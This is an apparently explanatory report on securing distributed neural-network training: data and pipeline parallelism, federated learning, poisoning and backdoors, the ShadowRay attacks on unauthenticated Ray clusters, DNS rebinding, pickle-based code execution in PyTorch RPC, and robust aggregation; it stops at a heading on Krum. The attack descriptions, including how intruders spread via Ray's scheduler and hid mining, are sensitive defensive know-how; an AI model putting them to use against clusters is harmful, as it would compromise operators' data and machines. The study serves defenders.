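# Security of distributed deep learning and the shortage of complete defence frameworks

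## How deep learning is distributed and where it can be attacked

Distributed deep learning means training or running one neural network on many machines at once. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large networks have so many parameters, and learn from so much data, that a single machine is too slow or has too little memory. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reported that one 8-gigabyte processor could train an image-recognition network of at most 82 million parameters on its own, while eight such processors using Google's GPipe library could train one of 1.8 billion. Clusters have since grown much larger. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's software for carrying data between more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in a single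 cluster.

In distributed deep learning, every participating machine has some influence on the result. A false value from one machine can enter the shared model, and the values that machines exchange can reveal the data they were computed from. Security researchers study who can read, alter or stop the computation, and at what point. They have produced many individual defences but, arguably, very few tested systems that protect several points together. Whether that description is fair depends on how the machines divide the work, who owns them, and what counts as such a system.

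### One training step

*PyTorch Distributed* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) divides training into a repeated cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. In the forward pass, the program feeds an example through the network's layers to obtain a prediction. A loss function then measures the prediction's error as one number, the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The optimizer then moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient to reduce the loss. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the move.

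The smallest possible network multiplies its input x by a single parameter w. Suppose w is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², where y is the right answer. For an example with x = 1 and y = 9, the prediction is 10, the loss is 0.5, and the gradient, (wx − y)x, is 1.

Now suppose that four workers share the job, a worker being a machine or process that does part of the computation. Each has its own copy of w and one example with x = 1; the right answers are 9, 8, 7 and 8. The workers compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the mean is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, every copy of the parameter goes from 10 to 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.8. For R workers with gradients g₁ to g_R, parameters θ and learning rate η, the rule is

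θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

and a geophysics paper, *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), gives it in this form for a network trained on several GPUs. The arrangement is data parallelism: every worker holds the whole model and computes on different data. Its great convenience is that, if all copies start out equal and apply the same averaged gradient, the outcome matches what one machine would have computed from all the data.

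The example shows two weaknesses. First, if the fourth worker sends −14 instead of 2, the mean becomes −2 and every copy moves to 10.2, away from all four answers. The formula has no way to distinguish this gradient from an honest one. Second, anyone who knows that w was 10 and x was 1 can work out from the first worker's gradient that its right answer was 9. Data can rarely be recovered from real networks by subtraction, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the previous model and one participant's gradient are sometimes enough to infer a training example.

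### Four ways to divide the work

The workers in the example can average their gradients through a parameter server, a central machine or group of machines that keeps the parameters. In the design described in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, by Li, Andersen and colleagues, each worker computes a gradient on its share of the data and pushes it to the servers. The servers combine the gradients and update the parameters, and the worker pulls the new values. (These servers add the gradients without dividing by the number of workers, so the learning rate in the example would have to be 0.025 to arrive at 9.8.) Workers communicate only with the servers, so whoever runs the servers can read each worker's gradient separately and can change the parameters that everyone receives. Whoever runs a worker has that worker's data and gradient and the parameters it pulls.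 On sparse problems such as predicting clicks on advertisements, those parameters can be a small fraction of the model (7.8% on average with 100 workers in one test), but workers training a densely connected network can't limit what they pull in this way.

The server is one kind of aggregator, which is anything that combines the workers' updates into one change to the model. An update is the gradient, or the change in parameters, that a worker sends. All-reduce combines updates without a server. Every participant contributes an array of numbers, the system sums or averages the arrays, and every participant gets the result (*NEURON-Fabric*, 2026). All-reduce and related operations now carry much of the traffic in training and serving language models, according to *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

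How much an all-reduce discloses depends on how the software implements it. In the simplest version, each worker broadcasts its gradient to all the others, so every worker can read every gradient. Communication libraries usually avoid this waste, for instance by arranging the workers in a ring and passing the gradient round in pieces. Each of R workers then transfers 2(R − 1)M/R bytes for a gradient of M bytes. For the 800-megabyte gradient in the geophysics paper, that comes to 1,200 megabytes per worker with four workers, and it stays below 1,600 however many join. Each worker receives one raw piece of its neighbour's gradient, then running sums. At the end it holds the average, from which it can subtract its own share. In the example, the four gradients add up to 8 and the first worker's is 1, so that worker can work out that the other three add up to 7. With only two workers, subtraction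 would reveal the other's gradient completely. All-reduce also cannot begin until every participant has joined, so one stalled worker can hold up the rest.

All-reduce, and a parameter server for a dense network, both require each worker to hold the entire model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by dividing the layers into consecutive stages and giving each stage to a different worker. GPipe, described by Huang and colleagues, splits each batch of training examples into micro-batches and sends them through the stages one after another, so that later stages need not wait for the whole batch. Each stage sends the next an activation, the intermediate output of a layer. In the backward pass, each stage returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation it received. The first worker handles the training inputs and the last computes the loss, while a worker in the middle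 has only its own layers and the numbers its neighbours send. When a pipeline runs a finished model, the stages send activations forward and nothing back.

Large jobs combine these methods. *PipeTransformer* (2021) gives an example in which four GPUs form two pipelines of two stages each. Activations move along each pipeline, and then the GPUs that hold the same stage average their gradients by all-reduce. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of the Apertus language model on the Alps supercomputer, which used pipeline stages within a job of 4,096 GPUs. When a job combines methods in this way, the same machine can leak or corrupt both activations and updates.

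Federated learning is data-parallel training in which the data stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones or hospitals. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, the server starts each round by selecting some clients and sending them the current weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates to change the shared model. Google has trained parts of its Gboard phone keyboard this way. A typical application on mobile devices uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. A client often takes many training steps before it reports, so it usually sends a change in parameters rather than a single gradient.

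Information flows much as it does with a parameter server, but the machines now have different owners. A client's operator can read the model in every round the client joins. Without further protection, the server's operator can read every update in every round. The data also differ between clients (known as non-IID data), so honest updates differ too, like the gradients of 1 and 3 in the example, which were both correct.

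*Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes split learning alongside federated learning. Split learning has elements of a pipeline. Each client runs the first few layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which completes the forward pass and returns gradients.

### The attack surfaces

An attack surface is a place where an attacker can reach a system. Security engineers usually sort the damage into loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), loss of integrity (someone alters data, code or results) and loss of availability (the work stops or becomes uselessly slow). Ma and colleagues classify distributed learning by what the participants share, whether data, models, extracted knowledge or results. This scheme is natural for studying what leaks between participants, but it covers little of the software that starts the job or the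 machines that run it, so the table divides the system by attack surface instead.

| Surface | What an attacker reaches | What is at stake | Who could attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job control | The scheduler and the interfaces that start code on workers and admit machines to the job | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Outsiders who can reach the interface; other users of the cluster; insiders with credentials |
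| Messages between machines | Gradients, activations and commands in transit | Confidentiality and integrity; availability, through delay or loss | Anyone on the network path; whoever controls a compromised gateway |
| Updates | The contents of each worker's contribution | Integrity of the model; confidentiality of the training data; availability, if learning fails | A dishonest or faulty worker; a curious or dishonest aggregator |
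| Activations | Intermediate outputs, and the gradients returned for them | Integrity of the model or its answers; confidentiality of the inputs | The operator of another stage; the server in split learning |
| Stored weights | Saved checkpoints, workers' copies and the finished model | Confidentiality, through theft; integrity, through substitution; availability, through deletion | Intruders in the storage system; insiders; participants who hold a copy |
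| Hardware | Memory, processors and firmware | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | The owner or host of the machine; anyone with physical access |

Job control comes first because an attacker who has it can reach most of the other attack surfaces. Anyone who can submit a job can run code on the workers, and that code can usually read the data, gradients and weights there. Attackers have used this route against internet-exposed clusters running Ray, an open-source system for spreading programs over many machines. Federated learning has a similar attack surface, since each client runs a program that the server supplies.

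Messages and updates need separate rows because they call for different protection. Encryption and authentication keep outsiders from reading or changing a gradient in transit, but they don't stop an authorised worker from sending a false one. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) also notes this limit of channel security. A worker that may send anything, through malice or a fault, is usually called a Byzantine worker. Poisoning is the corruption of training through false data, updates or intermediate results. It may ruin the model or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

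Updates are easier to check than activations. When four workers in a data-parallel job send values for the same parameter, an aggregator can at least compare them. A stage in a single pipeline receives one set of activations from one predecessor, so it has no comparable values to check them against. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that this is a main reason why defences from federated learning do not carry over directly to pipelines.

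How training is divided also affects how easily the weights can be stolen. With ordinary data parallelism, every worker holds a complete copy, so compromising one machine is enough. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only its own layers, so a thief would need to compromise every stage to get the full model. Federated clients normally receive the shared model, so keeping the weights secret is a poor defence there.

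Distributed training can lose availability without any attacker. For the parameter server paper, Li and colleagues collected three months of logs from one large internet company's cluster. In those logs, 7.8% of machine-learning jobs of about 100 machine-hours failed, as did 24.7% of those of about 10,000, mostly because the job lost machines or had to make way for other work. The second figure is rough because it covers only 77 jobs. A defender therefore cannot assume malice when a worker disappears or sends nonsense, and an attacker can disguise an attack as an ordinary fault.

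### Three settings of trust

The security of distributed training depends on who controls the machines, even when the averaging formula is the same. When one operator owns all the workers in a data centre, designers commonly assume the workers are honest. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that all workers are trustworthy and that no information leaks to malicious parties. Its title uses "decentralized" in a different sense from the one that matters for security, which is training over the internet on machines whose owners need not trust each other. The assumption is reasonable for research on speed, but an intruder who gets inside such a cluster may find few further barriers because, as Avent and colleagues observe, any machine in it can read any part of the dataset. The likely attackers are intruders, insiders and, in a shared cluster,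 other users. If the operator rents the machines, the cloud provider also has to be considered, because it physically controls the hardware.

A federation has several owners and some basis for cooperation between them. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) distinguish two forms in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. In the cross-silo form, the clients are organisations, usually fewer than a hundred. In the cross-device form, they are typically mobile devices, and there can be millions of them. The difference matters a good deal for security. A hospital in a federation of ten is identifiable, is probably under contract, and has a record that the others can inspect. A phone in a federation of millions will probably take part only once in a given task, and the server cannot address it individually, so it is hard to judge by its history. Five per cent or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop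 out for innocent reasons such as a low battery.

Both forms also need an assumption about the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but inspects everything it receives, while a malicious one may also tamper with the training. Protection against an honest-but-curious server may fail against a malicious one, so a claim that a federated system is "private" means little unless its designers state which kind of server they assumed.

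In an open network, anyone with suitable hardware can join, and workers are not bound to behave well by a contract or by common ownership. One person may register as many workers, which is called a Sybil attack, so a few people could control most of the workers. Lu and colleagues note that projects of this kind rely mainly on pipeline parallelism, which they say needs fewer exchanges than data parallelism and makes better use of computing resources. They rank attackers by strength: the weakest can only cause hardware failures, a stronger one can steal data during training, and the strongest can alter activations and gradients in transit. This ranking suits an attacker who begins as one worker among many, but it fits less well an outsider who takes control of the scheduler and gains all of these powers at once.

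Even an open network usually relies on some central trust. Someone has to choose the model, the training algorithm and its settings, and someone has to investigate when training goes wrong. Avent and colleagues make this point about peer-to-peer learning, where clients average their models with their neighbours' without a server.

### Defences and defence frameworks

Here, a defence is a single mechanism, such as an encrypted channel, a rule that limits extreme updates, or a protected area of memory. A defence framework is a design that states a threat model, covers several attack surfaces together, and has been built and tested as a whole by its designers. A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and which parties are trusted.

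The claim that defence frameworks are scarce depends on a working definition of the term, which researchers use much more freely. Lu and colleagues call their design for catching tampering between pipeline stages a robust training framework, but by the stricter working definition it is closer to a single defence, because it guards little besides the traffic between stages. There would be no shortage if any software containing a defence counted as a framework. If a framework had to protect all six surfaces against every attacker, there might be none at all, and the shortage would simply follow from the definition.

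A joint test is needed because one defence can remove what another needs, so a system built from separately tested parts may not be sound. For instance, a protocol that hides individual updates from the server also hides them from a procedure that looks for false ones. Dang and colleagues therefore advise against inferring compatibility from how well each defence works alone. Avent and colleagues had already called for end-to-end systems in which several techniques overlap, so that privacy weakens gradually if one of them fails. They named this principle "Privacy in Depth". It can guide the construction of a framework, but it is not itself a framework.

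Some cases will remain doubtful, such as Prochlo, a system that Avent and colleagues discuss. Prochlo collects reports from many clients and combines several defences in one design: protected hardware, a mathematical limit on what the results disclose about any one person, and signed evidence of which code the hardware is running. But all of them protect the privacy of the people who report, and none is meant to stop a client from reporting something false. Whether Prochlo covers "several attack surfaces" depends on whether one counts the components it protects or the kinds of attack it resists.

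## Ray and PyTorch: cluster software that trusts its network

Distributed training needs software to start the workers, assign their tasks and carry messages between them. Many AI projects use Ray for this. PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, has its own distributed functions that do much of the same work. The developers of both assume that anyone who can reach the cluster over the network has permission to use it. This assumption keeps the software simple and may do no harm on a closed network. But if the operator leaves the cluster open to the internet, a stranger can run programs on it, and attackers have been doing so since 2023.

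### From one request to a whole cluster

A Ray cluster has one machine that coordinates the work, called the head node, and usually others called worker nodes. Ray's developers list three building blocks on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Tasks are functions that run somewhere in the cluster, actors are worker processes that keep their state between calls, and objects are values that any node can fetch. For example, training software can make each data-parallel worker an actor with its own GPU. The programmer states how many processors a task needs, and Ray's scheduler finds a node that has them.

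Developers often submit work from another machine. Ray therefore provides a dashboard, a web page for inspecting the cluster, and alongside it a Jobs interface, which runs commands sent to the cluster in web requests. For years neither required a password. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post on the blog of Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, Saglam (2025) acknowledged that anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster.

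The missing check is listed as CVE-2023-48022, a public label for a reported security flaw. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw critical. An attacker can exploit it without an account, unusual conditions or a user's mistake at the time of the attack.

One request is enough because a submitted job is an ordinary Ray program. Its command starts on one machine, with whatever permissions Ray has there. From that machine, it can get a list of nodes from Ray and schedule tasks on each of them, as a training job would. The code can read the data and weights on each worker, and any passwords the legitimate job was using. Bishop Fox, a security company that reported the flaw to Anyscale, warned that an attacker could also obtain highly privileged credentials for the surrounding cloud account,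 according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*.

Ray does little to protect its legitimate users from one another. The official documentation page *Security* states that several jobs can share a cluster, but that Ray does not try to isolate them and has no access controls for the developers who use it. The page recommends a separate cluster for any work that needs isolation. Two research groups that share a Ray cluster are therefore trusting each other with their data and models.

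### The ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software that protects applications while they run, reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw in a campaign it named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), part of the non-profit's public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The attacks began about two months before the flaw had a CVE entry. They hit organisations in sectors including education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals. The intruders mined cryptocurrency on the victims' GPUs, read files of password hashes and used another program to gain full administrative control of machines.

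Oligo found a second campaign in early November 2025, which it attributes to different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reconstruct the campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0* from the payloads, the job histories on compromised dashboards and the attackers' changes to their own code, and think it may have started as early as September 2024.

To find victims, the attackers sent a harmless test job to large numbers of internet addresses. The job instructed the receiving machine to contact a server that the attackers were watching, so any contact showed that the machine would run a stranger's code. This method spared the attackers a slower search, and Lumelsky and Elbaz note that it also helps to evade defences that look for ordinary scanning. The attackers then sent real jobs, which looked up the size of the machine and the user's permissions. When a job failed, Ray's log recorded the error, which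 the attackers could read and use to correct their code.

The attackers then used Ray's scheduler to spread the intrusion. The scheduler normally chooses a node for each task, but a programmer can also assign a task to a particular node, for example because the data are already there. The attackers' program listed all the live nodes and assigned one copy of the malicious task to each. They didn't need a second flaw or a stolen password to move between machines, and their activity would have looked like ordinary Ray traffic to a monitoring system. They also used captured clusters to look for other exposed clusters, so the operation was somewhat like a computer worm.

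Most of the visible activity was cryptocurrency mining. The software took about 60% of the available processors, apparently to let the owner's work continue and avoid an investigation. It gave its processes the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle although a process was holding 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. The scripts also killed rival miners and blocked their network connections, because several criminal groups had broken into the same machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer that a language model wrote parts of the code from its comments and structure, which is plausible but hard to prove from style.

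The attackers took data as well as computing time. They copied database credentials that jobs had kept in environment variables and configuration files, including a password with full control over a production database. On some machines they also had access to proprietary models, source code and users' requests to applications. One server was connected to shared storage that held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz document that the attackers could reach these files, but do not show that the attackers copied the weights or describe any attempt to corrupt a model during training. The attackers had enough access to do both, and a less conspicuous intruder might have done so.

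Removing the attackers' scripts from code-hosting sites had little effect. The attackers kept the scripts on GitLab, and compromised machines fetched a new copy every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours.

### How far the evidence goes

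Oligo has a commercial interest in the threat, and much of the apparent corroboration relies on its own reporting. Every item in MITRE's entry cites Oligo. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, repeats the claim of thousands of compromised servers but credits it to Oligo. Anyscale did not dispute the first campaign. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* reported that Oligo had contacted the company with evidence of attacks on "misconfigured" clusters, and Anyscale released a tool for finding open ports. This shows that Anyscale took the evidence seriously, but it isn't an independent investigation. The account of how the attacks worked is detailed and fits Ray's documented behaviour, so there is little reason to doubt the mechanism, but the scale of the attacks is much less certain.

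Using data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet as "over 200,000" in one place and "more than 230,000" in another. They state that some of these servers are honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and that only a portion are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, but they don't say how large that portion is. Accounts that report 200,000 hijacked servers are wrong.

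The growth is also hard to measure. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new figure with the "few thousand" exposed servers of early 2024, but a caption in the same report describes a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000. Censys found 315 hosts with exposed dashboards on 28 March 2024. The companies may have searched for different signs of Ray, so one scanner may miss a dashboard that another recognises. Many operators seem to expose Ray to the internet, but these figures don't show much about how quickly their number has risen.

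### Who should provide the isolation

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), written after researchers had published five flaws in Ray, explains why the company left the interface open. Anyscale fixed four of the flaws but declined to treat the fifth, the lack of authentication, as a vulnerability or even a bug. It argued that Ray is meant to run code on request, so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. One of the four repaired bugs, which let a malformed web address run code through the dashboard, illustrates the argument. Anyone who could send that address could also have asked the dashboard to run the same code, so the fix did not reduce what an attacker could do.

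Anyscale had also considered adding authentication but decided against it, fearing that users would rely on it and neglect network security. The worry is reasonable, because a password on one interface does not protect the other ports through which a cluster's machines communicate. But the decision relied on users isolating their clusters instead, and the exposed servers are evidence that many don't. In the same post, Anyscale did accept that authentication could be useful as an extra layer and promised to add it in a future release, which it did two years later.

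Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that when a maintainer disputes a flaw and releases no patch, an administrator who installs every update remains exposed. They add that code scanners can't recognise the attack because it looks like normal use of Ray. They conclude that organisations need to monitor their software while it runs, which is what Oligo's product does. Their point about upgrades doesn't depend on the product, though, and the vulnerability databases support it. The OSV entry for CVE-2023-48022 lists no fixed version but gives 2.49.2 as the last affected one. An automated check that relies on this range would pass Ray 2.52.0, which still shipped with authentication switched off. A separate VulnCheck advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, covers that version and rates the default 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

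Part of the disagreement is about who "the user" is. Ray's documentation distinguishes developers, who write the programs, from platform providers, who supply the machines and are responsible for a controlled network. In a large company these may be separate departments. A graduate student who rents a few cloud machines is both, and may not have read the page that assigns the second role. The arrangement can work well where there is a separate platform provider. Anyscale's own hosted clusters had authentication all along. *Implementing best practices*, from the software company Red Hat, describes how the company's OpenShift AI 3.0 platform automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster a customer creates. Those left with the open interface were mostly people who installed Ray themselves, and they were probably the least able to secure it.

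Anyscale's port checker only partly helps this group. It lists the ports that Ray is using and asks an outside server to try to connect to them. A successful connection is a useful warning, but a failed one doesn't rule out exposure. Anyscale cautions that a firewall may forward some other external port to the same service.

### A web page inside the boundary

Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, allowed attackers to take control of Ray even when it was not exposed to the internet. Many people run Ray on their own laptops for testing, where the dashboard accepts requests from programs on the same machine. Those programs include the web browser, which runs code from every site the developer visits, so a malicious site could use it to send requests to Ray.

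Ray's developers had foreseen the danger and tried to block requests from browsers. Browsers send a User-Agent header with each request, which traditionally begins with "Mozilla", and Ray rejected requests whose header began that way. However, the rules for web scripts allow a page to change the header. Firefox and Safari follow those rules, but Chrome does not, so the attack didn't work in Chrome (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*).

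The browser has a second barrier, the same-origin policy, which restricts how a page can interact with any site other than its own. Attackers can get around it with DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates site names into network addresses (DNS). When the victim opens the malicious page, the attacker's DNS server first gives the site's true address, then a little later gives the address of the victim's own machine for the same name. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page's script communicate with Ray as though Ray were part of the site. By combining the two tricks, an attacker could run commands on a developer's machine when the developer visited a page or was shown a malicious advertisement.

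Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the check with proper controls on requests from browsers. Two days later, in an assessment included in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted only a proof of concept. On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch the software or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines it sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam accepted the listing as accurate. The listing is the strongest evidence of attacks on Ray from a source with no commercial interest, but it concerns only this flaw and doesn't confirm Oligo's account of the ShadowRay campaigns.

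The fix covered requests that create or change something but missed requests that delete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), a web page could therefore still remove jobs or shut down Ray's model-serving component in versions up to 2.53.0 if the dashboard was reachable. The gap threatened availability but did not let the page run code.

The flaw undermines the idea of a trusted network more than the ShadowRay campaigns do, because those campaigns hit Ray users who had ignored the instructions. A developer who ran Ray on a laptop behind an office firewall had arguably followed them, and the attack came through a program that had a legitimate reason to be inside the boundary. The practical consequence, as Saglam writes, is that every host and service within the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work.

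### Ray's token authentication

Version 2.52.0 also brought the authentication that Anyscale had promised in 2023. It requires every node and client to present a token, a long secret string, with each request. The feature was off by default, as VulnCheck's advisory noted and Saglam himself wrote in August 2026, although his announcement of November 2025 had described it as "opt-out". The official description of the older flaw, in OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), now mentions that customers can choose to use tokens, but the record still marks the flaw as disputed.

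Ray is turning on token authentication by default in two stages. Version 2.59 does so for local clusters, according to Ray's guide to the feature. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, dates that release to 2 October 2026. When a script starts a new cluster on a single machine, Ray 2.59 creates and uses a token automatically. When an operator starts a head node by hand, Ray enables authentication only if a token already exists. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. Version 2.61 is to extend the default to all clusters, including those with many machines. According to Ray's development documentation for that version, a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. The latest release on PyPI is 2.60.1, so this change has not yet shipped. The clusters that ShadowRay attacked had many machines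 and valuable GPUs, so they get the safer default only in the second stage.

Even then, existing installations will keep their old behaviour until someone upgrades them. Eight releases between 2.53.0 and 2.58.0 made up just over half of Ray's downloads in the quarter that pepy.tech reports, and all eight support tokens but leave them off. Download counts include repeated downloads by automated test systems, so they don't show how many clusters are running each version.

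All users of a cluster share the same token, so it can distinguish them from outsiders but not from one another. The token never expires. By default Ray stores it as readable text in the user's home directory, and anyone on the path of an unencrypted connection can copy it, so Ray's developers advise against exposing a cluster to the internet with a token alone. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a description of the design, much of Ray's internal communication passes through shared code that checks the token automatically, but anyone who adds a new web service to Ray has to add the check by hand. A protection can easily miss one kind of request, as happened with the delete requests.

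### Messages that run code

Ray's documentation mentions another way to run code on a cluster, which involves the format of messages. Processes on different machines can't share a Python object directly, so the sender serialises it into a string of bytes and the receiver deserialises the bytes to rebuild the object. Python's standard tool for this is pickle, and Ray makes heavy use of an extended version called cloudpickle.

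A pickled message is more like a list of instructions for building an object than a description of data. Some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so the instructions can include a call to a named function with given arguments. A legitimate message might name a function that creates an empty table, but an attacker can name one that runs a system command. The receiver executes that command while loading the message, so checking the object afterwards can't prevent the attack.

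PyTorch's distributed software includes a remote procedure call (RPC) system, which lets one process run a function in another and get the result back. This helps when a model is spread over several machines and the workers need to exchange more than arrays of numbers. In June 2024 researchers reported the system as a vulnerability, CVE-2024-5480. According to the original description, kept in the change history of NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a worker could send a serialised function to the master node, which would deserialise and run it without checking which function it was. An attacker who controlled one worker could therefore take over the machine that had started the training job.

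The organisation that had issued the number withdrew it on 2 October 2024, and the public record marks the entry as rejected without giving a reason. Less than a month later, a similar report appeared as CVE-2024-48063, this time about RemoteModule, a PyTorch feature for placing part of a model on another machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) records that several parties dispute the report because the behaviour is intended, but it also lists version 2.5.0 as fixed. An administrator could conclude either that upgrading solves the problem or that there was never a problem. In both cases, it is still unsafe to expose PyTorch's RPC system to an untrusted network.

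The record links to PyTorch's security policy, where the project's position closely resembles Anyscale's. The policy has warned that the distributed features are for internal communication only, have no authorisation protocol, send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive. On this view, RPC is working as intended when it runs remote code.

A network boundary around the cluster is easier to maintain for PyTorch than for Ray. Ray's dashboard is a web service that people open from their own computers, so operators are constantly tempted to make it reachable. PyTorch's workers normally communicate only with each other, which gives operators less reason to open their ports. But the boundary is weaker for PyTorch against attacks from inside the cluster. The reported attack on RPC goes from a worker to the master, both of which are inside the boundary,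 so if an intruder takes over one machine in a job, the others have no protection from it. A single company may find this risk acceptable in its own data centre, but in training among strangers it would give every participant control of the others' machines.

The same programming habit has turned up in software that runs finished models. Large models often need several processes or machines to answer a single request, and these exchange messages much as training workers do. In November 2025 Oligo reported a family of flaws it named ShadowMQ, in which inference programs received pickled objects through ZeroMQ, a common messaging library. Developers had copied the unsafe pattern between projects, spreading it to products from different companies. Meta had already replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in the affected part of its Llama Stack software. GRIEF, a study that used fuzzing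 (feeding a program many generated inputs until something fails), reported 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference servers.

### What each protection would stop

Authentication, network isolation and message formats that cannot carry code are the protections that keep recurring in these disputes. They act at different points, and the table compares them against the attacks that an operator of Ray or PyTorch might face. It assumes a shared token like Ray's and a single boundary around the cluster.

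| Attack | Authentication | Network isolation | Safe message format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger submits a job to an exposed interface | Stops it, unless the token has leaked | Stops it | No effect, since the job is code in any format |
| A web page reaches Ray through a developer's browser | Stops it, because the page cannot read the token | Often no effect, since the browser is inside the boundary | No effect |
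| An eavesdropper copies the token from the network | No effect without encryption | Stops outsiders only | No effect |
| One user of a shared cluster reads another's data | No effect, since both hold the token | Helps only if each user has a separate cluster | No effect |
| A compromised worker sends a malicious object | No effect, since the worker holds the token | No effect inside the boundary | Stops it, unless the receiver also runs functions on request |
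| A worker sends a false gradient | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Either isolation or authentication would probably have been enough to stop the ShadowRay campaigns on most of the affected clusters, because the reported attackers came in through an interface that was reachable and required no authentication. With only one of these protections, a leaked token or a badly configured firewall could still have let some attackers in. Saglam recommends using both in his 2026 post and calls them complementary, whereas Anyscale had earlier feared that authentication would weaken isolation.

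Safe data formats solve only part of the problem. Gradients and activations are arrays of numbers, so a program can send them as a type, a shape and the raw values, with nothing for the receiver to execute. This would prevent attacks through pickle between workers that exchange only arrays. It can't make a job-submission service safe, because such a service exists to run the sender's code, and it can't secure an RPC system that will call any function by name. The designer of an RPC system would need to restrict it to a short list of permitted functions, which would remove some of the flexibility that people choose these systems for. The code that reads a safe format can also still contain ordinary programming errors.

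Encryption would protect the token and message contents in transit, and encrypted communication between GPUs also protects the gradients. None of these measures would stop an authorised worker from sending a false gradient, such as the −14 in the four-worker example.

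## Robust aggregation: Krum and the attacks designed against it

Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a rule that limits how far a few false updates can move the result. The server must assume a limit on the number of Byzantine workers, conventionally written as at most f out of n, but it doesn't have to know which workers are Byzantine or why.

Krum, proposed in 2017, is probably the best known of these rules. Within two years, another group had defeated it with malicious updates that closely resembled those of honest participants. Much of the later work responds to that attack, and some of it has found limits that apply to every aggregation rule.

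### Averages, medians and trimmed means

In the four-worker example, the last worker sent −14 to make the mean −2. The other three sent 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the last worker can make the mean any number U by sending 4U − 6. For a mean of 1,000, it would send 3,994. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one worker can control the result in this way under any rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up. Giving a worker less weight doesn't help, since it can send a larger number to compensate. The exact calculation requires the other workers' updates, which their threat model lets the attacker see. An attacker who can't see them can still ruin the model by sending an extremely large update.

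The coordinate-wise median avoids this. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it received and keeps the middle one. If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the median always lies between two honest values, however extreme the others are. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and averaging, in which the server discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

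Suppose seven workers each send a value for one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35. Their mean, 1.0, is the target for the server's estimate. The other two workers are attackers, and both send −10. The mean of all seven values is about −2.14, so the model would move in the wrong direction. The median is 0.9. The trimmed mean drops two values from each end and averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives about 0.87.

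Both rules treat each parameter separately, so the resulting update may be one that no worker sent. Krum instead selects one worker's update and uses it unchanged.

### How Krum chooses an update

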